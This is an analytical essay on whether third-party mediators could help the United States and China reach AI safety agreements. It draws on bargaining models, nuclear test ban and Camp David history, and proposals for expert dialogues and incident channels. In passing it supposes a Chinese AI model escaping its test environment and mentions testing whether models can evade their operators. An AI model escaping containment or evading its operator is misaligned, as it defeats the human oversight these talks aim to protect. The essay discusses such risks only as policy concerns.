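A warning about the other side's resolve helps a government decide how much to demand. With many possible AI agreements, though, the question is whether the other side will cheat. If the two governments promised to hold back certain models until they passed safety tests, each would want to know whether the other was waiting.

Kydd (2005) models this problem in *The Honest Broker*, a working paper published as a journal article in 2006, and gets nearly the opposite answer. Each side either cooperates or defects, and the worst result for either is to cooperate while the other defects. Some governments are trustworthy, meaning they prefer mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other side, and some are not. The mediator has evidence about whether each government is trustworthy, and can vouch for it or warn against it.

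A mediator that only wants cooperation also fails here because it will vouch for everybody, and a biased one fails because it will vouch for its favourite even when it expects the favourite to cheat. The job requires a mediator that is what Kydd calls "exploitation averse", meaning it would rather see no agreement than see either side exploited.

Another constructed example shows how much aversion that takes. Suppose A will certainly keep its word but will sign only if the mediator vouches for B. The mediator values a kept agreement at 10 and no agreement at 0, and loses *x* if B cheats A. If its evidence about B is bad, B would keep its word only 20 per cent of the time. Vouching for B is then worth 2 − 0.8*x*, so the mediator will honestly refuse to vouch only if *x* is more than 2.5. If the evidence is good, B would keep its word 90 per cent of the time. Vouching is then worth 9 − 0.1*x*,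 so a mediator with an *x* above 90 would refuse to vouch for even a reliable partner.

This aversion could come from wanting a moderate outcome. Cheating improves a side's chance of winning outright, and a mediator who prefers a middle position would dislike an outright win by either side. This fits the abstract of the published version, Kydd (2006), which describes a suitable mediator as one that cares about the issue, has a moderate ideal outcome and does not find conflict too costly. On AI, such a mediator might be a country that would be worse off under either American or Chinese dominance than under a rough balance.

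The 2003 and 2006 results conflict less than they seem to, because much of the argument over bias is about definitions. The ideal mediator in the 2006 model cares a good deal about the outcome and prefers one between the two sides' positions, so it is not impartial in the 2003 paper's narrow sense. Kydd notes that another political scientist, Robert Rauchhaus, found "neutral" mediators credible about resolve, but Rauchhaus's neutral mediator also prefers an outcome in the middle.

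George Mitchell, the American who chaired the Northern Ireland peace talks, fits this argument less well. He told the parties that his only interest was in being helpful. Kydd points out that if this were literally true, Mitchell would have been useless for building trust, yet the talks produced the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Mitchell may have had stronger preferences than he admitted, or the parties may have needed him mainly for other tasks.

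A reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias. In a repeated version of the model, a mediator loses all future work if it vouches for someone who then defects. Kydd thinks this threat might restrain the UN or the Scandinavian countries, which mediate often, more than it restrained President Bill Clinton at the Camp David talks between Israelis and Palestinians in 2000. On his account, success there would have been a historic achievement, and a comparable second chance was unlikely. An AI deal between the United States and China looks more like Camp David. The penalty also works only if somebody notices the cheating, and a mediator that vouched for a government secretly training a forbidden model might keep its reputation for years.

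### One mediator with two loyalties, or two mediators

Kydd mentions an exception in a footnote to the 2003 paper but doesn't develop it. If a dispute has several issues, a mediator might agree with one side on one issue and with the other side on another, and so could be credible to both.

The dispute between the United States and China covers enough separate issues that one mediator could favour each side on a different issue. Consider a country whose companies lose sales because of American export controls, but which also worries about Chinese companies copying AI models. Because it shares Beijing's wish for looser controls, Beijing could believe its report that Washington would not loosen them further. Washington could likewise trust its account of how far Beijing would go to stop copying, since it wants the copying stopped too. But governments trade one issue for another. If looser chip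 controls were offered in exchange for action on copying, each government would have to judge which of the two the mediator wanted more.

Using two mediators, one trusted in each capital, avoids that question. Each would advise the government it favours about the other's resolve, and each could satisfy the honesty condition separately, provided its sympathy for that government was strong enough relative to its fear of a breakdown. The arrangement also works for the trust problem. Kydd shows that a biased mediator can be honest with the side it favours about the other side, because it doesn't want its friend exploited. It fails only when it has to reassure the rival, which neither mediator in a pair has to do.

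A pair of intermediaries, one friendly to each side, would still need a source of information. Kydd thinks good mediators are rare because those close to one side tend to know little about the other. Haig could judge British intentions well because he had long worked with British officials, but that history also made him useless to Argentina. Washington's friend would need to know China well, and Beijing's friend would need to know the United States well.

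Each mediator needs its own sources on the other country, because it can't rely on what the other mediator says. The mediator who favours China wants China to do well, so if its counterpart asks how resolved China is, it will say "very" whether or not that is true, just as Beijing would. Finding independent sources is probably easier for the mediator who favours China, since so much of American policy comes out in congressional hearings, court cases and the press.

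A pair of intermediaries might therefore do better with questions of fact than with questions of resolve. If a close American ally watched a Chinese safety test and told Washington it was genuine, Washington would have some reason to believe the ally. It would have much less reason to believe the same assurance from a government friendly to China.

### Britain, the non-aligned states and the nuclear test ban

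Both kinds of intermediary tried to help broker the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Britain, which had nuclear weapons of its own, favoured one side because it was an American ally. Eight countries outside the two blocs, including Brazil, India, Mexico and Sweden, had tried to help in 1962.

In the spring of 1962 the Geneva talks were stuck because the Western powers wanted international inspectors to be able to visit the site of a suspicious tremor inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union resisted. On 16 April the eight put forward a joint memorandum. United Nations records describe it as a set of new ideas for a compromise, which its sponsors did not intend as a complete treaty. They suggested that a commission of highly qualified scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, collect and interpret the data. If an event remained in doubt,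 the parties "could invite the Commission to visit their territories".

The dispute then centred on the word "could". In the United Nations transcript, the Soviet delegation insisted that the word made inspection voluntary and accused the West of reading a compulsory system into the text. A Western delegate pointed to the memorandum's call for ["effective control"]. Both sides could claim to take the memorandum seriously without changing their positions.

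The American delegation admitted as much in private. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, sent that May, it reported that for four weeks it had given the impression of serious interest in the memorandum while hedging its remarks as "mere tentative explorations". It had also turned the argument into one about whose interpretation was correct, which deterred the eight from saying what their own document meant, since doing so would have drawn them into a direct quarrel between East and West. The delegation worried most that the Soviet Union might produce a draft treaty based on the memorandum, which would have been much harder to deflect.

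The memorandum had limited success. A speaker at the United Nations later said it had "certainly unfrozen the situation", although the two sides had not used it quite as the sponsors intended.

Britain acted as an intermediary while allied with the United States. In March 1962 Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, proposed a joint appeal to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and sent President John F. Kennedy a draft. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the statement that followed, it repeated the British and American position that a treaty needed inspection inside the Soviet Union. Macmillan sent Kennedy a thirteen-page letter on 16 March 1963. According to a second State Department note, he wrote that the Soviet Union had accepted the principle of inspection and offered three visits a year, but the Americans wanted seven and the talks were deadlocked. A month later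 Macmillan and Kennedy sent Khrushchev a joint letter.

The negotiators never agreed on a number between three and seven inspections a year. Realtime1960s' *Agreement Reached on Nuclear Test Ban* recounts that, at the three powers' Moscow talks in July 1963, the Western delegates could not get the Soviet foreign minister to accept international inspection, so they left underground tests out of the ban. The United States and Britain had already proposed a limited ban, covering atmospheric and underwater tests, in April 1959, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency.

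Macmillan's admirers credit him with coaxing the Americans into the agreement. That would fit Kydd's theory well, since a close ally with the same view on inspection could urge Kennedy to try again without seeming to plead Khrushchev's case. The letters show that Macmillan pressed, but not how much difference it made. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had already given both Kennedy and Khrushchev strong reasons to want a treaty. Britain was also one of the treaty's three parties, and Macmillan's own minister initialled it, so "mediator" is a doubtful description of him. "Adviser" fits him better, and Kydd concedes that his model may seem to describe one.

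The comparison with the eight is also uneven because they were proposing terms, while Macmillan was trying to move one government. The eight ran into trouble because they wrote a sentence that each side could accept on its own reading, then declined to say which reading was right. Their trouble had little to do with whether anyone believed what they said about resolve. An outside group that drafted a definition of a "major" AI incident could easily run into the same problem. It would help if both governments agreed beforehand that the group could rule on what its words meant.

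Britain was also at most half of a pair of intermediaries, one close to each side. No Soviet ally appears to have pressed Khrushchev as Macmillan pressed Kennedy, though scientists from both blocs were meeting unofficially. The same imbalance exists today, since Washington has dozens of allies that could write letters like Macmillan's, several with serious AI expertise, while China's only formal treaty ally is North Korea. The intermediary close to Beijing would have to be a government that China trusts without an alliance.

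## The case for an intermediary with leverage

Kydd's mediators can only change what a government believes. A mediator with leverage can also change what the government gains by agreeing or loses by refusing, so it matters much less whether either government trusts what the mediator says about the other.

In *International Mediation*, Zartman and Touval (1985) made the classic argument for a mediator with leverage, drawing on eight case studies. They found that mediators usually want something for themselves, such as influence or a more stable region, and that governments accept a mediator, impartial or not, who seems able to produce a good outcome. For example, the United States accepted Algeria as a go-between in the Iranian hostage crisis of 1980 because the Algerians could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini.

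In their account, a mediator can carry messages, propose terms or, as a "manipulator", use resources to move the parties toward a deal. Leverage comes from the parties' own need for a way out of the conflict, from the mediator's ability to favor one side, and from rewards it can offer or withhold. At the 1979 talks on Rhodesia, for example, Britain threatened to favor a rival settlement that the white-led government had already made.

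Zartman and Touval had reservations about pressure. In the cases they studied, most of a mediator's leverage came from the parties' own need for a solution, which a mediator can make more urgent but can't create. Threats cause resentment and may lead a government to drop the mediator, and rewards run out.

*Intermediaries in International Conflict* (Princen, 1992) distinguishes principal mediators from neutral ones. A principal has its own interests in the dispute and enough resources to bargain with each side. A neutral has no direct stake and little to trade, so it relies on improving how the two sides talk to each other. A government has reason to guard its secrets from a principal, because it is bargaining with the principal too.

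A mediator with little leverage can sometimes get other countries to apply pressure. When Theodore Roosevelt mediated between Russia and Japan in 1905, he spent the first week of talks at his holiday home. After the Japanese asked him to do more, he proposed a compromise and got France and Germany to press both sides. Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, suggests that Roosevelt had held back because he thought he lacked the leverage to force an agreement.

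### What the United States paid for at Camp David

In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter spent thirteen days at Camp David with Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel. Sadat wanted the return of the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967, and Begin wanted peace and recognition. Israel would lose airfields by leaving Sinai, so the United States offered to help it build two new ones in the Negev desert. After Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979, Congress approved a $4.8 billion package. Israel got $3 billion, including $800 million in grants for the airfields, and Egypt got $1.8 billion, mostly in loans for weapons.

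The United States also promised to fly reconnaissance missions to check that both sides were keeping to the treaty, and to organise a multinational force if the United Nations did not provide one. The UN did not, and the American-organised force has been in Sinai since 1982. The United States separately promised Israel oil if it could not buy enough elsewhere, and support if Egypt broke the treaty. The flights and observers raised the chance of catching a violation, and the aid gave both countries something to lose.

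Carter also threatened at one point to denounce Begin's intransigence, according to *The Mediation Dilemma*, a review in The National of a later book by Beardsley. The review also reports Beardsley's view that Camp David is one of the rare mediated agreements to last, partly because of the close relationship between the United States and Israel.

Carter may get too much of the credit for the peace between Egypt and Israel. Beardsley (2006) points out that the two countries had already learned from five wars how damaging conflict was, and that Sadat had taken a large political risk by visiting Jerusalem in 1977. Neither leader wanted a high-profile summit unless it had a real chance of success. American money and guarantees probably helped two governments that were already close to peace.

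No third party could make the United States and China a comparable offer. The 1979 package would be worth a little over $20 billion today. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, five American technology companies alone expect to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. The United States, which mediated at Camp David, was also far more powerful than either Egypt or Israel.

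### Evidence from international crises

The main statistical comparison of mediation styles is *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006), which uses the International Crisis Behavior project's database of confrontations between states to study crises from 1918 to 2001. It compares facilitation (hosting and carrying messages), formulation (proposing terms) and manipulation. Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties reached a formal agreement and on whether mediation helped to end the crisis. Facilitation did most to reduce tension afterwards.

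In their summary of the study in *Research Digest*, Druckman and Waters (2006) add that formulation ranked second for reaching agreements but did not reduce later tension. As an explanation, they report that outside pressure gets the two sides to sign without teaching either much about the other's constraints.

The number of cases is small. Using the same project's data, Beardsley counted 436 crises, of which 131 had mediation and only 44 had manipulation. Mediators also choose where to use pressure. A great power was 29 percentage points more likely than other mediators to use manipulation, so some of manipulation's apparent effect could come from the mediator being a great power. But great powers also tend to mediate harder disputes, which could make manipulation look less effective than it is.

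Experiments partly avoid this problem because researchers assign mediators to groups. In *Mediating International Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) combined crisis data with experiments on human subjects and found that a manipulative style was more likely than a facilitative one to manage a crisis well. But their subjects did not have to live with the agreements for years.

### When the pressure fades

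In *Agreement without peace*, Beardsley (2008) also studied crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediation helps in the short run but can produce a less durable agreement than the parties would have reached on their own. Mediation can create artificial incentives to settle, which weaken as the mediator's influence declines and the parties' demands change.

The bargaining model from earlier shows how this happens. Suppose again that the outcome without a deal would be 0.5, with higher scores better for the United States, and that each side loses 0.1 if talks fail. Both sides gain from any deal between 0.4 and 0.6. If a third party threatens China with a further loss of 0.15 for refusing, China will accept anything up to 0.75, and the negotiators settle on 0.7.

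If the third party loses interest three years later, China would be better off with no deal, which is as good for it as a deal at 0.6, and would have good reason to break the agreement or demand new terms. A deal at 0.55 would have survived because it did not depend on the threat. It is therefore safer to use leverage to get two governments to settle within the range they both already prefer to no deal than to push one of them outside it.

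The statistical evidence for this danger is disputed. Ruhe and Volg (2021), in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, reanalysed the published results and found that crises with manipulative mediation were followed by substantially more stability than crises with no mediation. The advantage weakened and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Gentler mediation had no clear relationship with stability.

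Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure the yearly risk of collapse or the share of agreements that survive. Suppose agreements reached without a mediator have an 8 per cent chance of collapsing each year, while those reached under pressure from a mediator have a 2 per cent chance in each of the first five years and a 12 per cent chance each year after that. From the sixth year, the pressured agreements are the riskier ones. Yet after ten years 48 per cent of them would still be standing, compared with 43 per cent of the others, because so few collapsed early.

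In his reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (2021), Beardsley accepts that counting survivors makes the policy choice clearer and that gentler mediation does less for stability than he had found. But he maintains that the change in yearly risk is a proper test of the theory.

Beardsley advises reserving heavy pressure for stopping or preventing mass bloodshed. *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (Beardsley 2013) contrasts Bosnia in 1995, where American pressure and NATO bombing helped end the killing, with Rwanda. Outside powers pushed Rwanda's parties into the Arusha Accords of 1993 and promised peacekeepers, but the force arrived slowly and was weaker than expected. Extremists left out of the talks then carried out the genocide of 1994.

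By that rule, an intermediary should apply little pressure in ordinary AI talks. Pressure would be easier to justify in an emergency, such as an AI system spreading out of control while the two governments argued over how to respond. But several years of extra stability would be very valuable in AI. A testing agreement that held for five years would cover several generations of frontier models, and the two governments would probably need to rewrite it by then anyway.

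### Who could press both governments

The two governments hold much of the leverage in this dispute. Chatham House's *Trump’s treatment of US allies has weakened his negotiating position with Xi* (2026) lists American control of advanced chips, sanctions on Chinese purchases of Iranian oil, and the American consumer market as sources of US leverage. China has leverage through rare earths, which go into chips and magnets, and it holds 90 per cent of the world's processed supply, according to Fortune (2025). A third party that pressed either government would have to expect that government to use the same leverage against it.

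The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Ghori's *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* suggests that even a subtle Dutch signal of willingness to break ranks on China could have large effects. Such a signal would worry Washington more than Beijing. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell these machines to China, so another refusal would take nothing away from China. The Dutch government could still threaten to stop the sale and repair of older machines there, or offer to relax its controls.

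American companies depend on ASML indirectly, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips. If ASML stopped deliveries, the harm would build slowly, since installed machines would keep working. The United States could retaliate quickly, because ASML builds the machines' light source, a vital part, in San Diego. Tom's Hardware reports that a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, targets companies like ASML that don't comply with American restrictions. The Netherlands has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. A Dutch embargo would look like coercion to whichever government it targeted, and the Netherlands would probably lose any chance of mediating.

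**Memory chips.** AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, and Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* identifies two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, as the main producers. A threat to withhold memory would work faster than a threat to withhold lithography equipment, since every new processor needs more memory. In May 2026, MacDailyNews' *Trump admin looks to ease memory chip crunch with supply chain bloc* relayed a Nikkei Asia report that a worldwide shortage was getting worse, which makes the threat stronger.

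The pressure would fall mainly on American companies, because US rules already restrict sales of the most advanced memory to China. South Korea also has leverage over China through silicon. South Korea and Germany purify about 69 per cent of the silicon China uses, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Cambridge. But South Korea depends on American troops for its defence and belongs to Pax Silica, and both memory companies have large factories in China. South Korea could hardly use either threat without endangering its own security or its largest companies.

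The European Union could use access to its market as leverage by requiring any company that sells advanced AI there to meet safety conditions, perhaps taken from a draft agreement between the United States and China. This form of leverage would look the least coercive, because the rule could apply equally to every seller. It would affect American companies, which sell more AI services in Europe, more than Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. European businesses might lose access to the best systems, and the United States could respond with tariffs. The rule would also put only indirect pressure on the two governments, through companies that might prefer to lobby against it.

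**A coalition of middle powers** would spread the harm from retaliation across several countries and could put pressure on both the United States and China at once. In January 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called on democratic middle powers to work together. Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, argues that the EU and its members would have to play a major part. Some AI safety advocates want such a coalition to deter every country, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

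A coalition would have to stay united even though each member would have a reason to let the others take the risk. Washington has already recruited many of the most likely members into Pax Silica, which aims in part to reduce dependence on China. By May it had fourteen members, including India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Beijing could reasonably see a coalition of the same countries as an American project. According to the publisher's summary of *The Mediation Dilemma*, Beardsley also found that several mediators together do relatively poorly at securing lasting peace, partly because they find it hard to coordinate once an agreement is signed.

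### Pressure at the margin

A defender of the coalition could reply that it only has to make refusal a little more damaging or embarrassing for a government that is close to agreeing, which it can do without overpowering anyone.

In the earlier example of hidden resolve, the American negotiators did better by making the bigger demand if they put the chance that China was irresolute above 40 per cent. If a coalition could lower the United States' payoff from a breakdown by 0.05, that threshold would rise to about 45 per cent. A penalty of 0.2 would raise it to 57 per cent. The smaller penalty changes the decision only for negotiators whose estimate falls between 40 and 45 per cent, so the reply is right only about a government that is nearly undecided.

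Public embarrassment would be the easiest penalty to impose. Siniver (2022) found that a mediator's threat to blame one side publicly works when the mediator keeps it as a last resort, the target believes it, and the target is in a weak bargaining position at the time. A coalition could meet the first two conditions by agreeing privately on a modest request, such as a shared definition of an AI incident, and naming whoever refused it only after talks had failed. The third condition is harder to meet because neither Washington nor Beijing is often in a weak bargaining position.

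Public blame would also affect the two governments differently. China says it wants more countries to have a voice in AI rules, so refusing a request from a broad group of countries would be awkward. The Trump administration has campaigned against global governance of AI and might welcome the blame. The request could come from middle powers, or grow out of France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the UN secretary-general's appeal for a global framework on AI risks or Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact", all from November 2026.

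## The case for direct talks with no intermediary

The simplest objection to every intermediary considered so far is that the United States and China can talk directly. All their AI understandings of 2026 came from direct meetings. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, sees "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement", even if it starts small.

Using an intermediary also adds work. Both governments would have to vet it, agree on its mandate and trust it with secrets, which could take longer than the negotiation itself. American and Chinese companies build nearly all the frontier models, so direct talks would already include the officials who could change what those companies do.

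### Arms control without a mediator

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons through direct talks. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969 and in 1972 produced a treaty restricting missile defences and an interim freeze on missile launchers. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, negotiated some of the hardest points in private. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them. No third government wrote or guaranteed the terms of any of these agreements.

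Neutral countries hosted the talks, with the SALT delegations meeting in Helsinki and Vienna and the INF delegations in Geneva. But the United States and the Soviet Union handled the harder jobs of enforcement and monitoring themselves. Each could answer cheating by building more missiles, and each monitored the other by satellite and, under the INF Treaty, through its own inspectors. The comparison with AI is weakest on monitoring, because a government can count missile silos by satellite but can't use one to tell whether a laboratory tested a model before releasing it.

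Another Cold War precedent did not require a treaty. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recounts that the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A safer Soviet arsenal was in America's interest even if the Soviet Union gave nothing in return. RAND credits earlier contact between the two countries with helping this to work, and finds that the lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

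### Why a go-between may add nothing

Fey and Ramsay modeled a mediator that knows only what the two sides tell it, can't reward or punish anyone, and can't stop either side from walking away. They proved that if each side is hiding only how much it would lose if talks broke down, direct talks can produce any outcome that such a mediator could.

The earlier example of hidden resolve shows why. A resolute China would accept an American demand of up to 0.6, and an irresolute China would accept up to 0.9. Suppose China privately tells a mediator which type it is. If the mediator passes this on, the United States will demand 0.9 from a China that admits to being irresolute, leaving it with 0.1. An irresolute China would keep 0.4 by claiming to be resolute, so it lies. If the mediator says nothing, China has no reason to lie, but the American negotiators learn nothing and make the same demand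 as before. The mediator's own preferences don't change this, because China has reason to deceive any mediator whose word would change the American demand.

The general proof shows how two sides could replace the mediator. They can announce to each other the reports they would have given the mediator privately, then apply whatever rule the mediator would have used to turn those reports into a recommendation. If the rule involves chance, each side also announces a number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, which gives a fair draw as long as at least one of them chose at random. If either side departs from the result, both refuse to settle, which leaves neither better off than it would have been under the rule.

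That substitution fails when the two sides are hiding how strong they are, because openly announced reports can't conceal a side's weakness the way a mediator can. Ramsay later co-wrote *Mediation and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2012), which accepts the earlier result for resolve but finds that a mediator can do better than direct talks when the secret is each side's capacity to fight.

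The same paper considers whether mediation might reward countries for arming, since a mediator has to offer strong sides more. That worry applies to AI as well. In the model, mediation does as well as an ideal institution that could enforce its decisions and take their effect on arming into account. It does better than direct talks when arming is cheap, but only equals them when arming is expensive. Expense here is relative to the size of the prize, which nobody knows for AI, so it is unclear whether the very high cost of frontier AI favours direct talks.

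The historical evidence is less conclusive than the theorem. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed records of 688 disputes that began between 1937 and 1984. Disputes were more likely to end after a third party arbitrated or brought the sides together for talks. The estimated effect of go-betweens who acted before any independent fact-finding was also positive, but too imprecise to rule out either no effect or one as large as the arbitrators'. The association was clearer for third parties who offered a venue or otherwise made it easier to communicate. Fey and Ramsay treat this as a form of direct talks, since the outsider takes no part in the substance, but it is also evidence for having a host.

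They also cite an experiment by Wilkenfeld and colleagues, in which 212 students acted out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Pairs with a message-carrying mediator reached agreement more often than pairs without one, which fits poorly with the theorem. But the mediator did not make the outcomes more valuable to the students and may have made them less so.

The theorem does not apply to a mediator that has its own information. In 1990, for example, the American envoy Robert Gates used US intelligence and war games to persuade India and Pakistan that neither would gain from fighting. But the two sides may not believe such a mediator. In 2003, Alastair Smith and Allan Stam studied disputes about which side is more powerful and found that a mediator is not credible if it wants only peace or wants only its favourite to win. Kydd points out that they did not consider a mediator that favours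 one side and also dislikes war. This type is more realistic, and in Kydd's own model it is credible about resolve.

Fey and Ramsay allow other exceptions. A mediator can monitor behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden, or provide cover when two governments can't be seen talking. The United States and China don't need cover now, because their presidents meet publicly.

### Three ways to proceed without a treaty

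*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026) proposes a standing exchange between technical experts from government agencies, which would give direct talks a purpose other than a treaty. The experts would compare methods for testing and containing models, covering a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The agenda would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to restrict open-source AI.

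Neither government would do anything in return for a concession. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, to seek some constraints on both countries' AI, and think agreed red lines should wait until there is more trust. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. They think Biden and Xi negotiated only when and where to make it, because each already had his own reasons for keeping humans in control of the weapons.

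In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the word "parallel" from him, but Sheehan puts more weight than they do on what each government does at home. He expects each to make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. Talks would help both do this better and let each see roughly what the other was doing. The Americans could explain how they test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator, and the Chinese could describe their system of compulsory registration and testing.

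Sharing some safety techniques would also help a rival build better AI. Sheehan would share a technique if it improved safety much more than capability, such as one that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He regards binding agreements as a bonus. If China offered safety measures only in exchange for chips, he would want the United States to refuse, because he doubts that a grudging concession would lead to serious safety work.

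The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, argues that American and Chinese officials should get into the habit of talking before the first serious AI incident. Building that habit requires less agreement on substance than comparing test methods does. Officials mainly have to meet often enough to know whom to call and how the other side is likely to react.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a similar permanent forum. They draw lessons from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. They argue that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. Even so, China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the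 US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the meetings did not resume until 2024.

Suppose a Chinese model escaped from its test environment. Under Sheehan's approach, the main protection would be China's own safeguards, which earlier exchanges might have improved. Under MacCarthy and Schonander's approach, experts in both countries would already have compared containment methods and might have promised to contact each other about anything urgent. With the regular talks the institute favours, an American official would at least already know the person on the phone. None of the three approaches would let the United States confirm what China said about the escape.

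All three are modest partly because many Americans oppose anything stronger. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, supports talks and crisis channels but warns against letting them gradually lead to enforceable limits on American companies. The two governments have already gone a little further than MacCarthy and Schonander thought realistic in July, when the pair considered a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines too ambitious. By September the governments had an incident channel but still no agreed red lines.

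### When the talks stop

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 was meant to be the first of several, as *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) noted a few weeks later. More than two years then passed without another official AI dialogue, a gap that Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, called "remarkable".

The Geneva talks struggled partly because the two delegations were mismatched. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted to politics and trade. A competent host could have prevented this by settling the agenda and the delegations beforehand, but could have done little about the change of American president eight months later. Singer (2026), also at Carnegie, wrote just before the Beijing summit that there would never be a good time for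 this diplomacy, but that 2026 was much better than 2024. If so, the timing depended mostly on the two governments.

Soviet–American talks broke down too. The Soviet delegation walked out of the INF negotiations in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. Arms talks did not resume until 1985, but the two sides still signed the treaty in 1987 without a mediator. The missiles in dispute had changed little during the break, whereas AI companies released several generations of frontier models between the US–China talks in Geneva and the next official session. A similar interruption might therefore leave AI negotiators discussing systems that nobody uses any more.

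Another weakness of the current dialogue is who runs it. Hass and Chan report in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that Bessent's team at the Treasury was responsible for preparing Trump's May visit to Beijing, and Treasury officials spoke publicly about the visit's AI agenda. Bessent can reach the president and has a working relationship with his Chinese counterparts, which probably explains why AI talks happened at all. But his role also ties the AI dialogue to the trade truce. The INF talks survived three changes of Soviet leader, from Leonid Brezhnev to Mikhail Gorbachev, because both countries had professional negotiators who stayed with the subject. The AI dialogue relies much more on Trump, Xi and Bessent.

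An intermediary could keep scheduling meetings and circulating agendas while relations were poor, but it couldn't make either government attend.

### What each side would do anyway

The other difficulty would remain even if the talks never lapsed. Sheehan concedes that if Chinese officials say they are testing for a particular risk, the Americans can't simply take their word for it. He argues that a long technical conversation still shows whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. This is a good point, because expertise is hard to fake in front of other experts. But the conversation shows only what the officials understand, and a laboratory that knows how to run a demanding safety test may still skip it to save time.

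For many precautions this doesn't matter. If a country loses 10 by running a test and gains 12 from it, it will run the test whatever its rival does. Now suppose that a country loses 30 by delaying the release of a risky model, but the delay makes each country safer by 20. If both delay, each gains 40 and loses 30, for a net gain of 10. If only one delays, it has a net loss of 10 while its rival gains 20. Each country therefore does better by releasing, whatever the other does, and "AI safety in parallel" produces the test but not the delay. The delay is subject to the commitment problem, which talking alone doesn't solve.

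The United States and China can already host their own talks, and direct talks carry messages well enough while relations are good, although nobody knows how the incident channel would perform in an emergency. Direct talks can also produce agreement on small requests, such as the alert line, but the two governments have yet to define an incident. Each country can punish the other for breaking an agreement by restricting chips or rare earths, much as the superpowers could respond with more missiles. These penalties are too blunt for a missed safety test, and neither government has promised to use them that way. Direct talks do almost nothing to verify compliance. Washington and Moscow could check on each other because missiles were visible, but Washington and Beijing have no equivalent yet for AI.

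## Do biased or impartial mediators succeed more often?

Theorists have found reasons to prefer an impartial mediator, a biased one or none at all, so political scientists have compared hundreds of past mediations, mostly in territorial disputes and civil wars. Some found that biased mediators did better, and others found that impartial ones did. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted and which disputes they studied.

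### Why the record is hard to read

Researchers have no agreed definition of successful mediation. In 1994 the United Nations, the United States, Russia and Portugal brokered the Lusaka Protocol between Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA. Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, cites it as a success for a team of mediators. Full-scale war resumed four years later, so whether Lusaka counts as a success depends on whether a researcher measures signed agreements or lasting peace.

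Bias is even harder to measure, because researchers can't observe a government's real preferences and have to infer them from trade, alliances or past support for one side. In 2008 the political scientist Burcu Savun distinguished absolute bias, a mediator's closeness to one side, from relative bias, which also takes into account its closeness to the other. Suppose a country does $60 billion of trade a year with the United States and $55 billion with China. It leans strongly toward the United States on the absolute measure but hardly at all on the relative one. According to Menninga, Savun argued that relative bias matters more to the outcome.

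The most serious difficulty is selection. Mediators don't handle a random sample of disputes, because they have to want to get involved and both sides have to accept them. The invented numbers below show how this can make a good mediator look bad.

| | Easy disputes settled | Hard disputes settled | All disputes settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 40 of 100 |
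| Mediator B | 56 of 80 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 60 of 100 |

Mediator A is better at both easy and hard disputes, yet B has the better overall record because most of B's disputes are easy.

Gartner and Premack (2014) think something similar happens to regional organisations of governments. Civil wars affect neighbouring countries, so these organisations are usually biased, and neither governments nor rebels much want them as mediators. The two sides turn to them only when the war is costly, victory is unlikely and there are few alternatives. Regional organisations therefore mediate the wars that are hardest to settle, and their strengths, such as a shared culture and a long-term interest in the region, are hard to see in the results.

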